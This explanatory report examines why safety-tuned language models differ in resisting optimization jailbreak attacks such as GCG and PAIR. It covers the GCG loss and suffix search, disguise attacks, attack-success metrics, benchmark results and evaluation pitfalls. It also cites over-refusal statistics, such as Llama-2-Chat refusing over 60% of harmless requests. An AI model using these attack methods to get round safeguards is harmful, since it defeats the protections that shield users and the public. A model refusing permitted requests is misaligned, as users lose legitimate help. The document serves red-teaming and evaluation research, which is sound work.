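# Why some safety-tuned language models resist optimization attacks and others do not

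## What an optimization attack is and how resistance to it is measured

Safety tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but in 2023 researchers showed that a program could find them reliably by repeatedly changing a prompt, scoring each version, and keeping the changes that brought the model closer to complying. This kind of automated search is called an optimization attack. Models that refuse almost every plainly worded harmful request still differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks, and it is not obvious why.

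### How a chat model is made

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers used in that computation, to make some continuations more likely and others less likely.

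Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the training data, the intermediate stages and the final parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the version with 32 billion parameters, this phase and two short follow-up phases took about 47 days, and all the later training took about nine.

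A base model continues whatever text it is given, including a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Its outputs were harmful in 68.6% of cases, compared with 0% for the chat version, which Meta had safety-tuned.

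In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers. To teach refusal, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million examples covering chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and other subjects. Of these, 10,957 come from CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets included.

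Preference optimization uses comparisons instead: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer. As *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, that reward model then guides repeated adjustments to the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the reward model out and trains on the pairs themselves. *WildTrace* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that the training tries to make small:

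L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|q) / π_ref(y⁺|q) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|q) / π_ref(y⁻|q) ) ) ]

Here q is the prompt, y⁺ the better answer and y⁻ the worse one; π is the probability under the model in training, and π_ref the probability under a fixed reference model. E is an average over the data, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability, relative to the reference, faster than the worse one does. For a harmful request, the better answer can be a refusal and the worse one a set of instructions, so the model is trained on what to avoid as well as what to produce, whereas imitation alone provides no signal about what to avoid. The Olmo 3 recipe uses about 150,000 of these answer pairs after supervised fine-tuning.

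### What a learned refusal looks like

This process produces very uniform refusals. On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable".

These openings affect the rest of the answer more than stock phrases normally would. Qi and colleagues took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety tuning, and forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful outputs dropped from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. This makes sense because a text that begins by declining rarely goes on to give instructions, and the base model has learned that pattern from ordinary writing. At least in models like these, much of what safety tuning achieves may therefore come from quite a small change that makes a refusing opening very likely and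 an agreeing one very unlikely.

### How a gradient-guided search works

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. With the parameters, a person can calculate the exact probability of any reply to a prompt. They can also calculate gradients, which estimate how that probability would change if one token in the prompt were replaced with another. Companies that offer a model only through a website normally don't give users access to its gradients.

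Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built an attack on this access and named it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends a string, often meaningless to a reader, known as an adversarial suffix. The search tries to lower the following loss:

L = −log p(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

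The agreeing opening is a short phrase with which a compliant answer would begin. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the phrase's probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. If the opening has four tokens, each with probability 0.1, the phrase has probability 0.0001 and the loss is four times 2.3, or 9.2. If the search finds a suffix that raises the phrase's probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69 and the phrase is five thousand times as likely as before.

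At each step, the program uses gradients to find single-token swaps that seem likely to lower the loss. It then computes the true loss for a sample of these swaps and keeps the best one. It has to check the true loss because tokens are discrete, and a gradient estimate that holds for a tiny change can be wrong for a complete swap. This is much of the reason earlier automatic searches had so little success against safety-tuned models.

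The loss measures only the opening of the reply. A model that has begun to agree will often continue, and the attack relies on this tendency, which mirrors the one described above for refusal phrases. But a reply can open agreeably and then turn into a refusal or nonsense, and the loss would be just as low. A judge, as it is called in this literature, therefore has to read the whole reply and decide whether it is harmful. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model.

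Researchers can also search for one suffix that works on many requests. When a suffix found on one model also works on another, they say the attack transfers.

### Searches that rewrite the prompt in plain language

Some optimization attacks steer the search with a second language model instead of gradients. This model reads the target's reply, rewrites the prompt in ordinary prose and tries again. PAIR is a widely used attack of this type. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classes it as a black-box attack, which needs only the target's replies, and contrasts it with attacks that use the target's token probabilities or internals. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish methods that optimize text directly from those that use a language model as the optimizer.

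*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) gives a single definition that covers all of these. The attacker's task is to find any prompt P for which JUDGE(LLM(P), G) is true, where G is the harmful goal and LLM(P) is the model's reply. The definition does not restrict how the attacker finds P.

A defense that stops one attack may not stop another. Chao and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as improbable. On Vicuna-13B, an open-weight chat model from 2023, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 3%, but PAIR's stayed at 69%. The researchers reused prompts found without the filter, so a search that took the filter into account might do better. A model that resists both attacks may still be vulnerable to others. GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat in 3% of cases and PAIR in none, but a different automated search succeeded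 in 90%.

### The measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked harmful requests that the judge says the model carried out:

ASR = harmful requests carried out under attack ÷ harmful requests attacked

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write this out for the common case in which the attacker gets several tries. With n requests, up to K replies to each, and J = 1 when the judge counts reply t to request i as a success:

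ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K ]

Attack success rate (ASR) is counted per request, so a request with one success in K tries counts as much as one with K successes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, with no change in the model or the attack. ASRs based on different numbers of tries therefore measure different quantities, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions rest on comparisons of roughly this sort.

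An ASR also says little without knowing what the model does when nobody attacks it. The harmful compliance rate (HCR) supplies that:

HCR = plainly worded harmful requests carried out ÷ plainly worded harmful requests asked

The name varies. Qi and colleagues call this the harmfulness rate; the term here comes from Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, an audit of 21 open-weight models. Subtracting it from the ASR gives the part of the ASR that the attack added:

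rise in ASR = ASR − HCR

The resilience gap approaches the same quantity from the side of safe responses. It is the measure used in a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe:

resilience gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

If the judge labels every response safe or unsafe, and both rates come from the same requests with the same number of tries, the two measures are equal, because (1 − HCR) − (1 − ASR) = ASR − HCR. They can differ when a study counts requests on one side and individual responses on the other.

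A model that answers 3 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly and 45 of the same 100 under attack has an HCR of 3% and an ASR of 45%. Its safe responses fall from 97% to 55%, so its resilience gap is 42 points. A second model that answers 30 of the requests when asked plainly and 45 under attack has the same ASR, but its gap is only 15 points. The smaller gap does not mean the second model is safer, because it results from the model answering more harmful requests without an attack.

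Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in real models when they ran GCG against three open-weight models on 50 harmful requests each. The figures below come from a judge that scores how specific and convincing each answer is.

| Model | Harmful compliance rate | ASR under GCG | Rise in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 24% | 34% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 28% | 28 points |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 18% | 18 points |

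Vicuna has the highest ASR of the three models under attack but the smallest rise from its unattacked rate. Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has the largest rise. Neither ranking is very reliable, because with 50 requests a ten-point difference is only five requests. Vicuna's change in rank still shows that a study has to report both the attacked and unattacked rates.

The remaining measure concerns harmless requests:

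over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests asked

### Three separate properties

Refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly, refusing them under attack, and answering harmless requests are separate properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is a poor guide to how often it refuses them under attack. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports safe-response rates for several open models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests compiled by Zou and colleagues. Without an attack, Qwen-7B-Chat responded safely 100% of the time, Llama-2-7B-Chat 99.8% and Qwen2.5-7B 94.8%. With jailbreak prompts, these rates fell to 79.0%, 86.5% and 35.4%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three grew from about 5 points to about 51, and Llama-2-7B-Chat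 overtook Qwen-7B-Chat. The paper used jailbreak prompts in the broad sense, so these rates do not measure resistance to GCG specifically.

A model that refuses often may still refuse the wrong requests. Hasan and Biswas found practically no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across the 21 models they audited (r = −0.03). Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Hasan and Biswas did not search for adversarial prompts, so their results do not show how either rate relates to robustness under attack.

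A low ASR alone does not show whether a model recognizes harmful requests in disguise or refuses anything near a sensitive subject. A program that refuses everything would have a harmful compliance rate, ASR and resilience gap of zero, but it would be useless. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." No chat model is that extreme, but in the JailbreakBench tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted GCG so well, refused more than 60% of a set of harmless requests, while Vicuna-13B refused 9%. Chao and colleagues wrote those requests to match the topics of the harmful ones and acknowledge that some are borderline, so an ordinary user would probably meet fewer refusals.

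### The contrast that raised the question

Zou and colleagues first compared Vicuna and Llama-2 in the original GCG experiments. They attacked Vicuna-7B, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the hardest test, the search had to make the model produce a particular harmful string word for word. It succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna and 55% on Llama-2. (They report 55% in the text but 57% in the table and summary.) An exact match needs no judge, so these figures are unusually free of scoring error. But they measure how precisely a search can steer a model's output, which is not quite the same as whether the model refuses.

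The same experiments also covered ordinary harmful requests, where any real attempt to comply counted as a success. The ASR was 99% on Vicuna and 56% on Llama-2 when each request had its own suffix. It was 98% on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2 when a single suffix was optimized over 25 requests and then tested on 100 new ones. Llama-2's higher ASR with the shared suffix seems odd, since a suffix optimized for one request should work better on that request than a general one.

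Later tests also found Vicuna more vulnerable than Llama-2-Chat, though the gap across all the tests ranged from 14 to 77 percentage points. In 2024, JailbreakBench reported that GCG succeeded 80% of the time on the larger Vicuna-13B and 3% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chao and colleagues attributed these figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported 34% for Vicuna and 18% for Llama-2-Chat. Some of the variation in the gap must come from the tests. The models were also trained differently. Vicuna learned by imitating another model's answers, while Meta also put Llama-2-Chat through preference optimization. Because the two also differ in their safety data and in how broadly they refuse, comparing them cannot show which difference makes Llama-2-Chat more resistant.

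## How far open models differ, and whether size explains it

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models, 24 of them open-weight, with 18 attack methods, although not every attack suited every model. The models are old now, but the researchers ran GCG against several sizes of the same model, so the results help separate the effect of size from other factors.

### What HarmBench showed in 2024

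Half of HarmBench's 400 text requests are self-contained. The others either come with a supporting document or ask for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to judge replies to all but the copyright requests. It counts a reply as harmful if the tested model clearly tried to carry out the request, even if it got the details wrong. They chose this rule so that a model would not look safe merely because it was incompetent.

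The table gives results for the 200 self-contained requests. Where a cell has several figures, they follow the order of the sizes.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Harmful compliance rate | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 7, 13, 70 | 0%, 0.5%, 0% | 34.5%, 28%, 36% |
| Orca 2 | 7, 13 | 41%, 44% | 56%, 58% |
| Qwen Chat | 7, 14 | 7%, 9.5% | 79.5%, 83.5% |
| Baichuan 2 | 7, 13 | 14%, 12.5% | 80.5%, 87% |
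| Koala | 7, 13 | 49.5%, 29.5% | 82.5%, 83% |
| Vicuna | 7, 13 | 21.5%, 13.5% | 90%, 87% |

The ASR under GCG differs by at most 8 points between sizes within a family, but by up to 62 points across the whole table. Mazeika and colleagues found the same pattern across six families and four attacks, and concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size.

Three of these families, Llama 2 Chat, Orca 2 and the version of Vicuna in this test, start from the same pretrained Llama 2 models. GCG succeeded against their seven-billion-parameter versions in 34.5%, 56% and 90% of cases respectively. Since these versions have the same size and pretraining, the differences must come from the training that turned each one into a chat model or from the instructions and formatting around the prompt.

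More safety training did not reliably mean more resistance. Baichuan 2's developers filtered the pretraining data, looked for failures by hand and used reinforcement learning with a reward model for harmlessness. Koala's developers only included some adversarial prompts in the fine-tuning data. Without an attack, Baichuan 2 carried out 12.5% to 14% of the requests and Koala 29.5% to 49.5%. Under GCG, however, the two families complied at nearly the same rate.

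Orca 2 has the second-lowest ASR under GCG in the table, even though its developers did not explicitly train it for safety and it carried out more than 40% of the plain requests. Good safety tuning probably does not explain this result, because another automated search, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter version 97.5% of the time. GCG may have worked badly on Orca 2 for some unrelated reason.

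That other search also illustrates one of the study's main findings, that no attack was effective against every model. It succeeded in 97.5% of cases on Orca 2 7B and 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. No model resisted every attack either. On the self-contained requests, most attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, but GCG exceeded that rate. GCG never succeeded on those requests against a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically to resist it, but a search that rewrites prompts in plain language succeeded against that model 76.5% of the time.

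How far models differ also depends on the kind of request. When a request came with a supporting document, GCG's success rate rose from 34.5% to 58% on Llama-2-7B-Chat but fell from 90% to 80% on Vicuna-7B, which narrowed the gap from 55.5 points to 22. Averaged across models, success rates varied little by subject, but Llama 2 was most vulnerable on misinformation, and Baichuan 2 on chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the training data influence which harms are easiest to elicit.

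### Newer models and a wider range of attacks

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, five of them open-weight, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attacks do not include GCG. Most disguise the request, for example by translating it, presenting it as a coding task or spreading it over a conversation, and some revise the prompt based on the model's replies. One language model judged the answers, a second checked the verdicts, and people settled the disagreements.

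| Open model | Parameters (billions) | Average ASR | Lowest ASR for any attack | Highest ASR for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 41.6% | 11% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 56.6% | 14% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 671 | 61.6% | 21% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 61.8% | 10% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 61.9% | 23% | 91% |

Only Llama-3-8B differs widely from the rest. Its average is 15 points below that of Qwen2.5-7B and about 20 points below those of the other three, which are nearly the same. It also had the lowest average of the five, about 36%, when Xu and colleagues repeated the test with requests chosen to overlap as little as possible with HarmBench.

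An average over 13 attacks depends heavily on which attacks are included. Llama-3-8B did better than Qwen2.5-7B against ten of them and worse against three. A third of the 15-point difference comes from one attack, which generates variations on ready-made prompt templates. It succeeded in 23% of cases against Llama-3-8B and 87.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B would still be ahead without that attack.

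The attack that succeeded most often against Llama-3-8B, at 97%, is also the most relevant to optimization attacks. It is the only one of the 13 attacks that Xu and colleagues put in the same class as GCG, that of searches guided by signals such as the model's token probabilities. It succeeded at least 91% of the time against each of the five open models. The large differences between these models on disguised requests almost disappear on this search.

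The five models come from four developers and differ in too many ways to show why Llama-3-8B has a lower average than Mistral-7B. Training is one possible explanation. Meta used supervised fine-tuning and DPO and cleaned the pretraining data for Llama-3-8B, whereas Xu and colleagues list only a system prompt as Mistral-7B's alignment method. But they also list safety-focused reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-v3, which did no better than Mistral-7B.

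Several closed models did much better. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average ASR of 16.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for open models, because a company can place filters around a model it serves, and outsiders can test only the model and filters together. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* that the cost of breaking a closed model varies more than a hundredfold between developers.

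### The open models of 2026

The MLCommons benchmark, published in October 2026, covers a newer group of open models. Maple and colleagues picked the most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and allowed at most one per company in each of two size classes. They selected ten models but lost two when their hosting service changed its offering.

Three of the remaining eight models are in the smaller class: Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The other five are in the larger class: Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

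Maple and colleagues used known techniques to transform each request in fixed ways, then sent the results to every model, with no second attempt. Some of the techniques involve a search, but it runs on other models and does not adapt to the one being tested. The benchmark therefore measures how well models refuse requests disguised in known ways. A model could do well on it and still be vulnerable to GCG or any other search aimed at that model.

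The attacks start from 264 plain requests, called seed prompts, with 24 for each of 11 types of harm. To choose them, the team tried about 12,000 prompts on 12 models. They kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, favored those that most of the others had answered safely, and then picked the final set by hand. This leaves room for an attack to produce more unsafe answers, but it also means that the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests and that some unsafe answers should be expected even without an attack.

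The judge scores each response on two scales: how far it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and how much practical help it gives. For most types of harm, a response counts as unsafe if it gets the top score on either scale, so a model can condemn a crime and still fail by explaining how to commit it.

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed.

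The average also hides a sharp difference between the smaller and larger models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly. If each model counts equally in the overall average, the five larger models must have had a mean gap slightly below zero.

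The attacks increased unsafe responses most in the categories where the models had been safest. For violent crime, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.56% (3 of 192) to 16.67%. For indiscriminate weapons, which include weapons of mass destruction, it rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Sexual content had the highest initial share, 20.31%, which fell to 17.67%. Under attack, the shares for all 11 types of harm were between about 15% and 23%. Some of this pattern follows from the starting points, because an attack has more refusals to undo when models nearly always refuse.

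The rate of unsafe responses also varied with the type of attack. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The other reported categories, which include unusual encodings and small changes to the wording, had rates between 12% and 15%.

### What a negative gap could mean

A negative gap does not prove strong resistance. Maple and colleagues give several possible explanations and say they cannot tell from their results which ones apply. The model may fail to understand the disguised request and so give a harmless answer. The judge may fail to recognize a harmful answer in an unusual format. The model may also have learned to spot the disguise and refuse whatever comes in it. That would be real resistance, but to the disguise rather than the harmful request, so a new disguise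 might get around it.

HarmBench has a similar case among its older models. Orca 2 13B carried out 44% of the self-contained requests when asked plainly, but only 28.8% when Mazeika and colleagues added a suffix optimized over many requests. Nobody had trained Orca 2 to detect attacks, so the suffix probably just confused it. Confusion seems a less likely explanation for the larger models of 2026, which are far more capable, though heavily encoded prompts might still confuse them.

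Small gaps could also be due to chance. Each model answered 264 plain requests, so an unsafe rate near the 11% average has a 95% margin of error of nearly four points either way. GPT-OSS 120B's gap of 3.3 points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The smaller models' mean gap of 21 points is much too large to attribute to chance.

The judge is a bigger problem. It missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labeled harmful and flagged 37.9% of those they had labeled safe. Nine people labeled an initial 40 responses and largely agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labeled the other 819.

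The judge's false positive rate of 37.9% cannot apply to the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every model behaved perfectly, and the reported rate under attack is 18.65%. The labeled sample probably contained more responses that were hard to judge. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the results.

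Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to compare models. This assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on every model, which they acknowledge may not be true. If the judge is less accurate on one model's style of answer, that model's gap could shift by several points in either direction.

### Does size explain the differences?

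The split between smaller and larger models in the MLCommons results suggests that larger models resist attacks better, and a study of GCG found a similar pattern. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open models on requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack success rate was 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Tan, Li and colleagues suggest that a larger model's loss changes in more complicated ways as the prompt changes, so the search gets stuck more easily, but they did not test this explanation separately.

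Mazeika and colleagues, however, found no relation between size and robustness within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Models in one family usually share a developer and much of their data and training procedure, but Tan and colleagues compared three models from three developers, which differed in more than size.

In HarmBench's results, larger models can appear more or less resistant depending on which families are compared. GCG's ASR is 90.5% on Zephyr-7B, 58% on Orca 2 13B and 36% on Llama-2-70B-Chat, which looks like a strong benefit from size. But it is 34.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 75% on SOLAR-10.7B and 87% on Vicuna-13B, which looks like the opposite. Both trends come entirely from the choice of families. Even if size had no effect, there would be a one in six chance that the ASRs of three models decreased as size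 increased.

GPT-OSS-20B is also the only one of the three models that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This could matter a great deal because GCG's loss rewards an agreeing opening, and a model that reasons first has more opportunity to reconsider after that opening. Tan and colleagues observed that its reasoning often included an assessment of whether the response would be harmful. They think this works less well for code, where harmful intent is harder to recognize, and the model's ASR did rise to 12.3% on a set of coding requests. On the same set, the difference between the two smallest models largely disappeared, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 66.1% and Llama-3.2-1B at 63.4%.

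Tan and colleagues also gave every model the same fairly small search to keep the computing manageable. If the search progresses more slowly on a larger model, it may end before it finds a suffix that would have worked. A low ASR would then reflect the limit on computing rather than more robust refusals.

The two studies also cover different ranges of model size. Tan and colleagues' two smallest models have 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters, far below HarmBench's minimum of 7 billion. Refusals might become more robust as models grow to a few billion parameters and then stop improving, in which case both studies could be right. Testing this would require several small models from one family.

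The MLCommons results have some of the same weaknesses. They cover only eight models, and the two size classes contain models from different developers and generations. The mean gaps also depend on where the boundary between the classes falls. Gemma 4 31B is in the larger class, although its nominal size is exactly the smaller class's limit of 31 billion parameters. Its gap is negative, so moving it to the smaller class would lower that class's mean gap from about 21 points to below 16.

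The choice of attacks may also have put the smaller models at a disadvantage. Maple and colleagues tested different versions of each attack on Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the versions that worked best. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the three smaller models in the benchmark and also helped generate the prompts for one attack, so the team acknowledges that its gap may be too high. Gemma 3N's gap may also be too high if it inherited weaknesses from Gemma 2. The choice of attacks can't fully explain the results, though, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a negative gap even though the team had chosen the attacks partly for their success against an earlier DeepSeek model.

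Nothing in Xu and colleagues' figures suggests that size explains the differences. DeepSeek-v3 has almost a hundred times as many parameters as Mistral-7B but nearly the same average ASR. Qwen3-235B did slightly worse than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, although they are from different generations. Llama-3-8B, the most resistant of the five open models, is one of the smallest. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor stronger reasoning guarantees safety, and suggest that a capable model may sometimes reason its way around its own restrictions.

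Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack in simpler ways. A model that cannot read an encoded request will not carry it out, so it looks safe until it can understand the encoding. Copyright requests in HarmBench show a related effect. They count as successful only if the model reproduces the protected text. When asked plainly, Qwen Chat did so in 4% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 10% at 14 billion and 26% at 72 billion. This is probably because the larger models had memorized more, not because they were more willing to comply.

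Even within Llama 2 Chat, whether greater size appears to increase or reduce resistance depends on the test. When Mazeika and colleagues used one suffix for many requests, its success rate on the self-contained requests fell from 20% at 7 billion parameters to 8.7% at 13 billion and 5.5% at 70 billion. When they optimized a separate suffix for each request that came with a supporting document, the success rate was 58% for the two smaller models and 68% for the largest.

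Among the newer models, GPT-OSS comes closest to allowing a comparison of sizes within one family, though its two versions were tested with different attacks. The 20-billion-parameter version had a low attack success rate under GCG, and the 120-billion-parameter version had a small resilience gap under MLCommons's fixed attacks. These results would be consistent with OpenAI's training mattering more than the number of parameters, but a model that resists fixed attacks may not resist one like GCG, which searches for a prompt that works.

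## How much of the difference comes from the test

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which a search found a prompt that, according to a judge, made the model comply. If the judge is right, each success proves that such a prompt exists, but a failure shows only that this search did not find one with the computation it had. A low ASR can therefore mean that such prompts are rare or that the search was poorly suited to the model. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the choice of requests, the search and the scoring all add noise and bias, sometimes enough to make fair comparisons impossible.

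### When the search is at fault

GCG is designed to make a model more likely to begin its answer with a particular phrase agreeing to the request, and nearly all the phrases supplied with the standard sets of requests follow the same template. A model that would normally begin a helpful answer differently is harder to push into using that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is.

In a small test, Beyer and colleagues gave 25 models one harmless request for a blog post and measured each model's loss on an opening in the usual style. The losses varied widely, so the template does not suit all models equally. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B were both near the low end, so an unnatural opening probably does not explain why Llama-2-Chat resists GCG better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the second-highest loss, so GCG may make it look more robust than it is. Several models with special training against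 attacks also had very high losses, probably because their training data contained similar openings, and they may have learned to avoid the phrase more than the harmful content.

Mistakes in the software can have the same effect. Llama 2 begins every reply with an invisible whitespace token. GCG succeeded on 91% of 100 requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat when Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, and on 63% when they ignored it. Both figures are high partly because they counted a request as broken if the prompt from any step of the search worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, reasonable choices about formatting, token filtering and numerical precision moved the ASR between 71% and 85%, and removing the system prompt moved it further.

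Gradients can also mislead the search. Researchers found that some defenses for image classifiers had only made the gradients useless, and other attacks soon broke these defenses. With language models, gradients are only a rough guide even without such a defense, and a lower loss does not guarantee a harmful answer.

There is little direct evidence of how often bad gradients make a language model look robust. One warning sign is a model that resists GCG but fails against a search that uses no gradients. HarmBench contains two such cases, Orca 2 7B and the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG. Beyer and colleagues favor another possible explanation for the second case, which is that the training used the same openings that GCG aims for, while the attack that succeeded depends on them much less.

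A search can also run out of compute. GCG's usual settings require about 256,000 model evaluations per request, so many researchers test few requests or stop early. Tan and colleagues' fairly small search may have contributed to GPT-OSS-20B's ASR of 4.0%. Results also depend on which settings are chosen. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers two types of attack and three models, found that the success rate of an attack's best single configuration was 18 to 33 percentage points below that of all its configurations combined.

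Finally, many tests collect one answer per prompt and always take the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Chatbots normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 plainly worded harmful requests, 100 times each, using ordinary sampling settings. The model had complied with none in their main test, which used one answer per request. With 100 answers per request, a language-model judge found at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests, and a rough check by hand found one for 42%.

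Chouldechova and colleagues describe a misleading published comparison on Llama-2-13B-Chat, in which GCG had an attack success rate of 31% and a rival method had 89%. GCG got one answer per request, while the rival got 392 and was counted as successful if any of them succeeded. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. The same problem arises when someone compares two models using figures from different papers.

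### How judging changes the ranking

The judging method that takes the least compute is checking replies against a list of refusal phrases. Any reply that contains none of them counts as a success, including nonsense and answers to some other question. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. It ranked first of eight attacks by phrase matching, with an average ASR of 96.0%, but last when a language model judged the replies, with 2.7%. Many of Vicuna's replies only translated the request back into English.

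Tan and colleagues found a smaller but still large difference for GCG on AdvBench. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR was 93.3% with phrase matching and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. On coding requests, the gap between the two models was 12 points with phrase matching and less than 3 points with GPT-4o. Phrase matching was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely uses the listed phrases in its written reasoning.

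Nguyen and colleagues' results show how the judge affects a comparison of models. They ran GCG once on each model and scored the results in three ways:

| Judge | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna minus Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 34% | 74% | 90% | 56 points |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 4% | 24% | 36% | 32 points |
| Language model with scoring instructions | 18% | 28% | 34% | 16 points |

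The order of the models is the same each time, but the gap between Vicuna and Llama 2 ranges from 16 to 56 points. For PAIR, the order changes too. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the highest ASR of the three models (60%) when the classifier judged the replies, and the lowest (8%) when the language model did. Some of this difference may be due to how the researchers picked replies, because PAIR produces several per request and a separate scoring model chose which one the classifier judged.

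Reply length also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found in HarmBench that changing the number of tokens a model generates can move its ASR by up to 30%. A reply that is cut off early may include the model's initial agreement but not the refusal that would have followed. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that judges also make different errors on long and short replies. Researchers still do not agree on a standard length. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish its answer, as it would for a real user.

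A judge can favor one model even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for one answer per request:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

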